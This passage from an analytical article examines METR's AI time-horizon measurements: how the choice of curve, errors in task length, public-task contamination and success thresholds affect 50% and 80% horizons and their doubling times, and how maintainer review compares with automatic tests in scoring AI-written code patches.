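The horizon ratio depends only on the slope, so a penalty that flattened every curve made every ratio too large. The TH1 ratios in the table above are all from before the correction, so they are somewhat too high. But the ratio for Opus 4.6 is still above 10 after the correction, so the penalty can't be the main reason that ratio is so large.

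With the more flexible curve that Kwa recommends, the fit at one end would depend less on the fit at the other. METR hadn't used one when he wrote his note, partly because it wanted a method that readers could easily understand. It also had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters, and its calculations already required around 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals.

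### What other curves give

In its March note, METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. Some used a different curve, some gave less weight to surprising failures, and some smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. They lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100% compared with the standard fit.

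The table shows Opus 4.6's horizons under four of these methods. METR published exact values only for the horizons it had adjusted for errors in task length, along with the percentage change, so most entries are approximations calculated from those figures.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, METR's standard | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 9.9 |
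| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 8.8 |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.2 |

The ceiling allows for occasional failures on trivial tasks. METR's choice of 99.5 percent was inspired by research suggesting that people fail such tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. A 99.9 percent horizon doesn't exist under this curve, because no task is short enough for the model to reach that rate.

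The Weibull fit in the table implies a k of about 0.5, well below the 1 that a constant failure rate requires. If the model fails at a constant rate on each task, the tasks must differ greatly in their risk of failure per minute. Failures on very short tasks could also be lowering k, just as they flatten the logistic curve.

The choice of curve matters much more at 99 percent. For Opus 4.6, the standard logistic curve implies a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, and the Weibull curve implies about 8 seconds from the same runs. Using one slope for all models gives about two minutes. Ord's constant failure rate, with a half-life of 12 hours, would give more than ten minutes.

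METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks, and checking its predictions for the missing family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best on both measures of error. Several others, including the Weibull curve and METR's standard fit, came next and performed about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer one of these two shapes over the other.

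Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models and 12 accuracy metrics. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12, including all three that directly measure the quality of the 80% horizons. When they then replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve shared by all the models, their estimates improved on all 12 metrics.

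These results suggest that much of the rise in the measured ratios comes from noise in the individual slope estimates, but they don't prove that every model has the same slope. When the data are too sparse to estimate each slope well, a common slope can predict better even if the true slopes differ. If the slope is shared, each model's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by about 5, so it adds no separate information about reliability. Under Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve, the ratio also depends on where the horizon falls, and it is larger when the 80% horizon lies in the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes.

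### Errors in task length

All these fits treat the recorded length of each task as exact. METR estimated the errors in these lengths by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with later measurements. It found that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four.

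Random errors of this size in task length flatten the success curve. A task recorded as one hour might really take four, and the model's failures on it then lower the success rate at one hour. A one-hour task recorded as four hours adds unexpected passes among the longer tasks. The measured 80% horizon is therefore too short. The longest recorded lengths are also more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the 50% horizon of a model whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite.

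METR can't remove the errors in the task lengths, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the lengths by random factors, refitted the curves to 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise, and measured how the horizons changed. It then extrapolated the trend back to estimate the horizons without any errors.

For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon to 76 minutes. The ratio fell from 10.3 to 6.0. The other curves changed too, so the ratios became much more alike:

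| Curve | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, METR's standard | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| Weibull | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A ratio of 5 or 6 is therefore a better estimate for Opus 4.6 than the 10 that METR's standard fit gives. It is also close to the average slope METR found on its first suite in 2025. The adjustment is rough because it extends a trend into a range with no data. When METR added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the 50% horizon increased by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. METR tentatively estimates that 80% horizons in general should be about 20 percent longer, but it finds it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase.

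METR also tried a cruder test, reducing every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15 percent, and their 80% horizons changed less. Some 50% horizons remained above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of the lengths of a few long tasks can't fully explain the high figures.

Systematic errors in task length can move both horizons without changing the ratio between them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. But an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the 50% and 80% horizons equally, so only errors that vary from task to task, or grow with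 task length, can change the ratio.

### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15 percent of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so a model might have seen them or their solutions during training. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its 80% horizon fell less, from about 70 to about 51 minutes, so the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon dropped from 10.3 to 8.4.

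Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five long machine learning research tasks, which are all public. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three others, the success rate rose from 25 or 50 percent to between 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized these five. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program or a model, so METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

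The private-only result is still useful, because METR could reasonably have built the suite without those tasks. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, and that it is often enough to double or halve a horizon.

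## Whether doubling times agree across success thresholds

For models released between 2019 and April 2025, METR found almost the same doubling time at both thresholds, 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. The evidence for newer models is weaker because some methods assume the two horizons grow together, and the methods that let them differ give noisy results.

### The condition for equal doubling times

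The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by the horizon ratio. In base-2 logarithms, which count doublings, this becomes:

log₂(80% horizon) = log₂(50% horizon) − log₂(horizon ratio)

Each time the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon doubles, the 80% horizon falls another doubling behind. If the ratio has no trend over time, both horizons have the same doubling time. On METR's logistic curve, the ratio depends only on the slope, so giving every model the same slope makes the doubling time identical at every threshold, whatever the data. Random variation in the ratio between models makes the 80% trend noisier but doesn't systematically make it faster or slower.

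Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 4 months for 24 months, growing 64-fold. If newer models have flatter success curves, so that the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 5 to 10 over the same period, the 80% horizon grows only 32-fold and doubles every 4.8 months. If the ratio instead falls from 10 to 5, the 80% horizon grows 128-fold and doubles every 3.4 months.

The same flattening matters more at stricter thresholds. On a logistic curve, each doubling of the 80% ratio costs the horizon at success rate p a total of ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln 4 doublings. For the case where the ratio rises from 5 to 10, this gives:

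| Success threshold | Doublings in 24 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0 | 3.4 months |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 months |
| 80% | 5.0 | 4.8 months |
| 90% | 4.4 | 5.4 months |
| 95% | 3.9 | 6.2 months |
| 99% | 2.7 | 8.9 months |

A difference between doubling times of 4.0 and 4.8 months would be hard to detect with METR's data, but even with a difference that small, the doubling time at a 99 percent success threshold could be more than twice the one at 50 percent.

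### Models from 2019 to April 2025

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% success, well inside the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the 50% figure. Over the roughly 2,260 days between GPT-2 and o3, the two trends differ by 0.16 of a doubling, so the ratio between the two horizons falls by about a tenth. The choice of tasks made a larger difference. For models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes.

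The early part of the 80% trend relies heavily on the fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-2 has a 50% horizon of two seconds, so a ratio in that range would put its 80% horizon at half a second or less, which is shorter than the shortest task in the suite (one second).

A recent change also has little immediate effect on a six-year trend. If the ratio had doubled only in the last year, the 80% horizon would still have doubled every 228 days on average between GPT-2 and o3, which is inside the interval for the 50% horizon's doubling time. An interval for the difference between the two trends would be narrower, though, because many of the errors affect both.

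A more direct check is to look for drift in the ratio itself. A reader's comment on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online reanalysis of METR's data, lists approximate ratios for 12 OpenAI models. The oldest, a version of GPT-3.5, has a ratio of 3.5. The five versions of GPT-4 average 5.1, and the six later models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, average 5.2. The listed ratios show almost no drift after the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

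The reanalysis's author disagreed after regressing slope on release date using METR's official values. Among OpenAI's models, the curves became flatter over time, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. Across all companies, the trend became statistically significant only when the author added Claude Opus 4.5, whose ratio was 10.6. The next two highest ratios, 8.5 and 7.1, belong to DeepSeek's R1-0528 and xAI's Grok 4, which also came out in 2025. These three slopes could be the start of a real drift or just noise. OpenAI's models show little evidence of a drift since GPT-4.

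### Trends since 2024

The horizons METR first published for 2025 models suggest that doubling times differ widely between the 50% and 80% success thresholds. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the 50% horizon rose from 59 to 289 minutes, a doubling time of 3.9 months. The 80% horizon rose from 15 to 27 minutes, a doubling time of 10.6 months.

Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and the 80% doubling time depends heavily on how METR measured the second model. The newer suite gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, probably for the same model. Using that value as the endpoint shortens the 80% doubling time from 10.6 months to about 6, although this mixes two suites.

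Two published trends also seem to show slower growth at 80 percent. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, it gave a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for the 50% horizon since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon since late 2024, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If both rates applied to the same models for 24 months, the 50% horizon would double 8.2 times and the 80% horizon 5.7 times. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would grow from 5 to about 28. The highest ratio METR has published for a leading model is about 11, so a difference between thresholds can't account for the whole gap between the two rates.

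The starting date explains much of the apparent gap between thresholds. METR's doubling time for the 50% horizon is 131 days, or 4.3 months, if the trend starts in 2023 instead of 2024. Moving the start by one year therefore changes the 50% figure by about as much as that gap. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* separately applies METR's method to TH1.1 and reports a doubling time of about 4 months at 50%, close to the Institute's figure at 80%.

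METR also corrected its fit in March 2026, between the two publications, but the correction is too small to explain the gap. If the correction lowered the newest model's 50% horizon by 20 percent and left the oldest model's unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days measured over two years would become about 93 days. The Institute may also have included models that METR measured after January.

These trends assume steady exponential growth, which the data don't establish. The same reanalysis of TH1.1 found that four different growth models fit about equally well, although their forecasts differ widely. If growth is speeding up, a trend that starts later will have a shorter doubling time at any threshold. A fair comparison of thresholds needs the same AI models, task suite and dates for both, as in the 2025 paper.

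The newest doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, from METR's November 2026 update, according to Faisal, who cites The Information. The figure is reported without a success rate, but it presumably refers to the 50% horizon, which METR usually puts first. Without a matching figure for the 80% horizon, we can't tell whether the doubling times at the two thresholds still agree.

### Methods that assume the answer

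The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than METR's standard fit, which is some evidence that differences in slope are small compared with the noise. But using one slope gives every threshold the same doubling time, so the curve can't independently confirm that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, do find similar growth at both thresholds with a different method. They combine results from several benchmarks, including METR's first suite and SWE-bench Verified. Each model gets an ability θ. Each task gets a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

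p = σ(a(θ − b))

They then use METR's task lengths to convert difficulty into human time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies that time by about 2.26. Using the best model in each two-month period, they estimate that the 50% horizon doubles about every 6 months and describe the doubling time for the 80% horizon as similar.

This agreement also follows largely from the form of the statistical model. For an 80 percent chance of success, a(θ − b) must equal ln 4, so the task's difficulty, b, must be ln 4 / a below the AI model's ability, θ. Each task's discrimination, a, is the same for every AI model. If a were 0.7 for every task, every AI model would have a horizon ratio of about 5, and the doubling times would be equal. The doubling times can differ only if discrimination varies with task difficulty.

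Liu and colleagues count a METR task as solved if the model passed at least half of its runs on that task, so passing five of eight runs counts the same as passing all eight. Their 80 percent threshold therefore mostly measures how many tasks a model can usually do, and is weak evidence about its reliability from one run to the next.

Isotonic regression finds the success rates that best match the data, subject only to the rule that they never rise as tasks get longer, so it does not assume a common slope. With this fit, the 80% horizon depends mainly on results for tasks near that length and hardly at all on results for much longer ones. METR (2026) included isotonic regression among the alternative fits in its March note.

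For the invented six-task model, joining the success rates with straight lines on a logarithmic time scale gives a 50% horizon of 85 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes. An extra pass on each of the two longest tasks lowered the 80% horizon on the logistic curve. With isotonic regression, the same passes change neither horizon, because those tasks' lengths are far from both.

But the isotonic result depends heavily on the few tasks near each threshold. If one run on the 30-minute task changes from a pass to a fail, the 80% horizon drops from 34 to 23 minutes. Separate flexible curves for each model have also predicted unseen results less well than the logistic curve with a shared slope. The methods best suited to testing whether doubling times agree across thresholds therefore need more data than METR has.

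The choice of curve can reverse which horizon appears to grow faster, the one at 50% success or the one at 80%. In the earlier case, the doubling times were 4.0 months at 50% and 4.8 months at 80%. Among METR's reasonable alternative curves, the largest changes would lower the newest model's 50% horizon by 35% and double its 80% horizon. Together, these changes would make the doubling times 4.5 months at 50% and 4.0 months at 80%. Differences of this size in METR's recent data are not good evidence that the two horizons grow at different rates.

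### When difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length

A shared slope guarantees equal doubling times only if each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this requirement in their reanalysis of October 2026. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success are:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces joined end to end, that converts task length into difficulty. The curve can't fall as tasks get longer. All AI models share β and f.

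A horizon grows quickly while it passes through the flat range from 2 to 30 minutes. The 50% horizon reaches this range first, so when the 80% horizon passes through later, it can grow much faster than the 50% horizon even though every model has the same β.

As an invented example, suppose ability improves steadily at a rate that normally doubles a horizon every 4 months, but raising a horizon from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much improvement as one ordinary doubling. Outside that range, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon.

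| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 minutes | 48 seconds | 37 |
| After 24 months | 32 hours | 6.4 hours | 5 |
| Doubling time | 4.0 months | 2.7 months | |

The 80% horizon catches up because it crosses the easy range during these 24 months, while the 50% horizon had already crossed it. Over a longer period that included both crossings, the doubling times would be closer. A difference in doubling times over a short period could therefore be weak evidence of whether models are becoming more reliable.

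The real curve is less extreme than this, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method substantially changed the 50% horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three curves they plotted are nearly the same.

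They don't dispute METR's exponential growth. They didn't use release dates in their fit, so the trend appears only in the results. Their estimates of ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, closely match METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption may therefore mean that its trend tracks growing ability better than it tracks the actual task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

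This helps explain why the doubling times at 50 and 80 percent can agree on METR's chart. If models differ mainly in ability and the slope of the logistic curve stays steady, the two horizons follow parallel trends. Those trends could still bend at different dates when converted to actual task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might level off or rise sharply again beyond 30 hours, where METR's TH1.1 suite has no tasks. The 50% horizon would reach such a range before the 80% horizon, so the two could diverge for a time.

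### Errors in human times

METR's task lengths could also cause disagreement, since both horizons depend on them. ErnestScribbler tested this in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026 by carrying the uncertainty in the lengths through to the horizons and doubling times. The reanalysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and tasks with only an estimated length.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14 percent wider and some variations moved the horizons themselves far more. Errors that affect short and long tasks alike would produce this pattern, because they would move every model's horizon by about the same factor.

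An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data. If so, the recorded lengths of hard tasks would be too short for a typical participant, newer models' horizons would be too low compared with older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

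Suppose each tenfold increase in recorded task length is really a twelvefold increase. Measured in doublings, both horizons would then grow about 8 percent faster than METR reports, and both doubling times would be about 7 percent shorter. The error would also raise the horizon ratio, but in the same way for all models. The doubling times at the two thresholds would still agree, even though both published values were wrong.

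The reanalysis is therefore better evidence for the general pace of METR's trend than for agreement between thresholds. It varies the human times and does not show whether newer models' success curves have become flatter.

### A threshold set by human success rates

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares a model's success rate with that of METR's human participants on tasks of the same length, rather than with a fixed threshold. The model's human-relative horizon is the longest task length at which it succeeds at least as often as they did. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

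The author made this change because METR's human participants also did worse on longer tasks. Their success rate fell from 50 percent at 98 minutes to about 22 percent at 16 hours, and extending the curve gives 3 percent for month-long tasks. That figure appears to assume a calendar month of 720 hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7 percent. The author argues that if people would fail most such tasks, an AI system shouldn't have to pass half of them to count as human-level.

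The new horizon is the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human curve. If h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are the human values, the crossing is at:

t = h_H × (h / h_H)^(β / (β − β_H))

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, but its human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours. On tasks longer than 4.5 hours, people succeeded more often than GPT-5 because their success curve is flatter, with a slope of about 0.55 in natural logarithms compared with about 0.84 for GPT-5.

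Under this formula, the human-relative horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon even if the slope stayed the same across models. With a slope of 0.86, which corresponds to a horizon ratio of 5, the exponent is 2.75. Each doubling of the 50% horizon therefore produces 2.75 doublings of the human-relative one, so a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes about 2.5 months. The model and human success curves both fall as tasks get longer, so a modest improvement in the model's curve moves their crossing point a long way.

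Most of the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months can therefore come from the choice of comparison alone. Both figures use the same models, runs and task lengths. A shorter doubling time for the human-relative horizon doesn't mean that the models' success rates are improving faster than METR's chart shows. The human-relative horizon is better for judging whether a model has overtaken a particular group of people, and fixed thresholds are better for someone who needs the work to be right a certain share of the time.

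The measure also depends heavily on the slopes, because the exponent becomes very large as the model's slope approaches the human one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 0.86, the formula would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 32 hours. The author warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally.

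METR doubts that its human success rates show what people can do, because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The author tested a stronger human baseline, assuming that people succeed on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of 22 percent. The human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 then drops from a billion times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to slightly below it, at 36 minutes compared with 39.

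The author also thinks this horizon may not grow exponentially. If models' slopes reached the human slope and their success on short tasks stayed higher than people's, models would beat people at every task length, and the horizon would become infinite. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, fitted the trend better than an exponential, with 99 percent of the statistical weight in a comparison of the two. For the 50% horizon, the exponential had 55 percent. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that the result is sensitive to which models it includes.

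If the hyperbolic trend holds, models would overtake METR's participants at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if people succeeded on 80 percent of 16-hour tasks. The doubling time would also keep shrinking, so 1.9 months would be only an average over the period. The human-relative trend shows that a threshold that changes with task length can have a very different doubling time, but it has little bearing on whether fixed thresholds such as 50 and 80 percent agree with each other.

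### Whether higher thresholds follow the same trend

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the one at 50%. This is a reasonable working assumption for the 80% horizon, since it held closely from 2019 to April 2025 and the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons of OpenAI's models has drifted little since GPT-4. But recent data are also compatible with somewhat slower growth at 80%, as in the example where the 80% horizon doubles every 4.8 months and the 50% horizon every 4 months. The two trends are not fully independent evidence, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January.

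The expectation that doubling times agree is much less certain at a 99 percent threshold. A drift in the success curve's slope that is too small to establish at 80 percent could more than double the doubling time at 99 percent. Rare failures unrelated to task length, such as a model misreading a simple instruction, also matter because they limit how high the success curve can go. METR's alternative fit, for example, has a maximum of 99.5 percent.

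If every model has the same ceiling on its success rate and the same slope, the ceiling doesn't change the doubling time at thresholds below it. A rising ceiling makes the horizons just below it grow faster. Suppose models keep a slope of 0.86 and their 50% horizon doubles every 4 months, while the ceiling rises from 99.2% to 99.8% over 24 months. The 99% horizon then grows by an extra factor of five over that period, so it doubles every 2.9 months. Progress on rare failures could therefore make the 99% horizon grow faster than METR's chart suggests, while flatter curves could make it grow much more slowly.

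## Automatic tests and human review as pass criteria

A stricter pass criterion can shorten a horizon as much as a higher success threshold does. On one set of real coding tasks, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when its solutions were scored by automatic tests, but about 8 minutes when they were judged by developers from the same projects. There is much less evidence on whether a stricter criterion also changes the doubling time.

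### How a program decides a pass

When a task has an exact answer, the scoring program only has to compare the model's answer with it. For code, it usually runs a test suite, a collection of small checks on what the code does.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from real software projects. Epoch AI explains that each issue comes with two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The Pass-to-Pass tests already pass and should keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else. A model submits a patch (changes to the code) and succeeds if the patched code passes both sets of tests.

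Tests like these can't check whether code is readable, documented, or consistent with the project's conventions. The need for a test also limits which tasks can be in a suite. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring constrains the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended. Naam calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks. Having people regrade the same runs wouldn't remove that bias, because the messier tasks were never in the suite.

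Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that messiness lowers the trend line without making it less steep. But a program scored all of these tasks, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

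### Cut-offs on a continuous score

Kwa and colleagues base their pass thresholds for numerically scored tasks on human performance. For HCAST tasks, they use the participants' target score. For RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research tasks, they use the average human score. If human scores on RE-Bench are spread evenly around that average, about half of the people would fail. A model that performs exactly like them would pass half the time and have a 50% horizon of eight hours, which is the intended result. To reach 80% on these tasks, a model would have to beat the average human score in four runs out of five.

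The stronger version of the invented model passes three of its six runs on the eight-hour task and has a 50% horizon of about 7 hours. Suppose this task works like RE-Bench, and the six runs score 0.55, 0.80, 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.40 times the human average. The table shows the effect of changing only the cut-off.

| Cut-off, relative to the human average | Eight-hour runs passed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
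|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 6 | 9.7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 1.0 | 3 of 6 | 7.0 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 1.1 | 2 of 6 | 5.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 1.2 | 1 of 6 | 4.6 hours | 2.7 hours |

Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 1.2 halves the 50% horizon. An older model with a horizon of 30 minutes would probably fail the eight-hour task at any of these cut-offs, so its horizon would barely change. The higher cut-off would therefore lower the newest models' horizons and lengthen the doubling time.

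The cut-offs probably had little effect in METR's first suite, since only seven of the 170 tasks came from RE-Bench. When Kwa and colleagues used continuous scoring, with no pass mark, o3 was still above the long-run trend. The cut-offs matter more for later models such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon on TH1.1 depended heavily on five long research tasks.

Moving the target would also affect HCAST's task lengths, because they are based on the human attempts that meet the same target. With a higher target, more AI runs would fail, but the people who succeeded would probably have needed longer, so the recorded task length would increase. The horizon would therefore fall by less than it would if task lengths stayed the same.

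METR has also proposed a measure that needs no cut-off. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a human produce the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each one percent gain in speed. Six AI models had estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure counts improvements too small to meet a pass mark, but its results are in dollars, so they can't be placed on METR's time-horizon chart.

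### When a stricter criterion changes the doubling time

A stricter criterion divides each model's horizon by some factor, which can be called its penalty. Only a penalty that differs between older and newer models changes the doubling time. Suppose the 50% horizon by automatic tests grows from 30 minutes to 32 hours in 24 months, doubling every 4 months:

| Penalty for human review | Horizon at the start | Horizon after 24 months | Doubling time |
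|---|---|---|---|
| 4 throughout | 7.5 minutes | 8 hours | 4.0 months |
| Grows from 4 to 16 | 7.5 minutes | 2 hours | 6.0 months |
| Shrinks from 4 to 2 | 7.5 minutes | 16 hours | 3.4 months |

A fixed delay has the same effect as a constant penalty. If time horizons double every four months, and models pass human review on tasks of a given length 12 months after they pass the automatic tests, the horizon measured by review is always three doublings behind, or one-eighth of the horizon measured by tests.

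The penalty can be worked out from the share of passing runs that reviewers reject. If they reject a share r at every task length, the success rate by review is (1 − r) times the rate by tests. On METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon by review is then:

50% horizon by review = h × (1 − 2r)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon by tests and β is the slope. With a slope of 0.86, the penalties are:

| Share of passing runs rejected | Penalty |
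|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 37.5% | 5.0 |
| 45% | 14.5 |
| 50% or more | No 50% horizon |

If human reviewers reject 37.5% of the runs that pass automatic tests, an 80% success rate falls to 50%, so the 50% horizon measured by review equals the 80% horizon measured by tests. If reviewers reject half of the passing runs, a model's success rate can't exceed 50% on any task, however short.

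If r and the slope stay the same from model to model, so does the penalty. But when r is close to 50 percent, a small change in r changes the penalty a lot. A fall from 45 to 37.5 percent would almost triple the horizon by review, even if the horizon by tests did not change.

The penalty can also grow when reviewers treat every model alike. If reviewers find more to object to in longer work, r rises with task length. The penalty is then larger for newer models than for older ones, because newer models' horizons fall among the longer tasks.

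### METR's review of 15 submissions

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Experienced contributors had taken from 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran its code against the original human authors' tests, which the model could not see.

The model passed all the tests on 38 percent of runs (±19 points). METR's success curve for this model predicts a close figure, about 43 percent, for tasks of 1.3 hours, so these issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks of that length when scored automatically.

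METR staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues, after excluding runs in which the model had found the human solution online. They asked whether each submission was ready to merge into the project's official code. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem found | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
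| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five problems, so the result doesn't depend on one overly strict requirement. In one case, the model wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. It passed 26 tests and worked like the human version, but it was wordier and repeated work an existing function already did. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

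The four submissions that passed the tests would take an estimated 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time the original authors had spent on the whole task. A developer might save time by using the model, even though its success rate by METR's review was zero. METR calls these repair estimates very rough.

The sample is too small to estimate the rejection rate reliably. If reviewers would normally accept half of the submissions that pass the tests, they would reject four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic scaffold with little tuning. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether the penalty is constant or growing.

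METR noticed that problems other than faulty core functionality were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed. If this holds in larger samples, a model that gets better at making code work won't automatically get better at making it acceptable.

### Maintainers' review of SWE-bench patches

For its 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project's code. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their scores on this benchmark.

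The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the 500 issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

Almost all the patches the maintainers reviewed had passed the automatic tests. METR counted patches that failed as rejected. To check this, the maintainers looked at 31 failed patches on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

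METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so by their raw decisions even the human developers would miss an 80 percent success threshold. Most of the rejected patches were nearly good enough, as the maintainers rated about 85 percent of all 47 at least 80 percent of the way to acceptable. Some of the disagreement must therefore be a matter of taste.

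METR corrected for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68 percent, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent gets a score of 50. After the correction, the models scored on average 24 points lower in maintainer review than on the tests, and maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap in scores was 35 points.

The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent could become a score anywhere from 42 to 62. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But METR got similar results when it counted a patch as a pass if the maintainers rated it more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

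#### The gap in newer models

Scores from maintainer review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from automatic tests. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this could be chance. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between the two scores widened over time on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed on scikit-learn.

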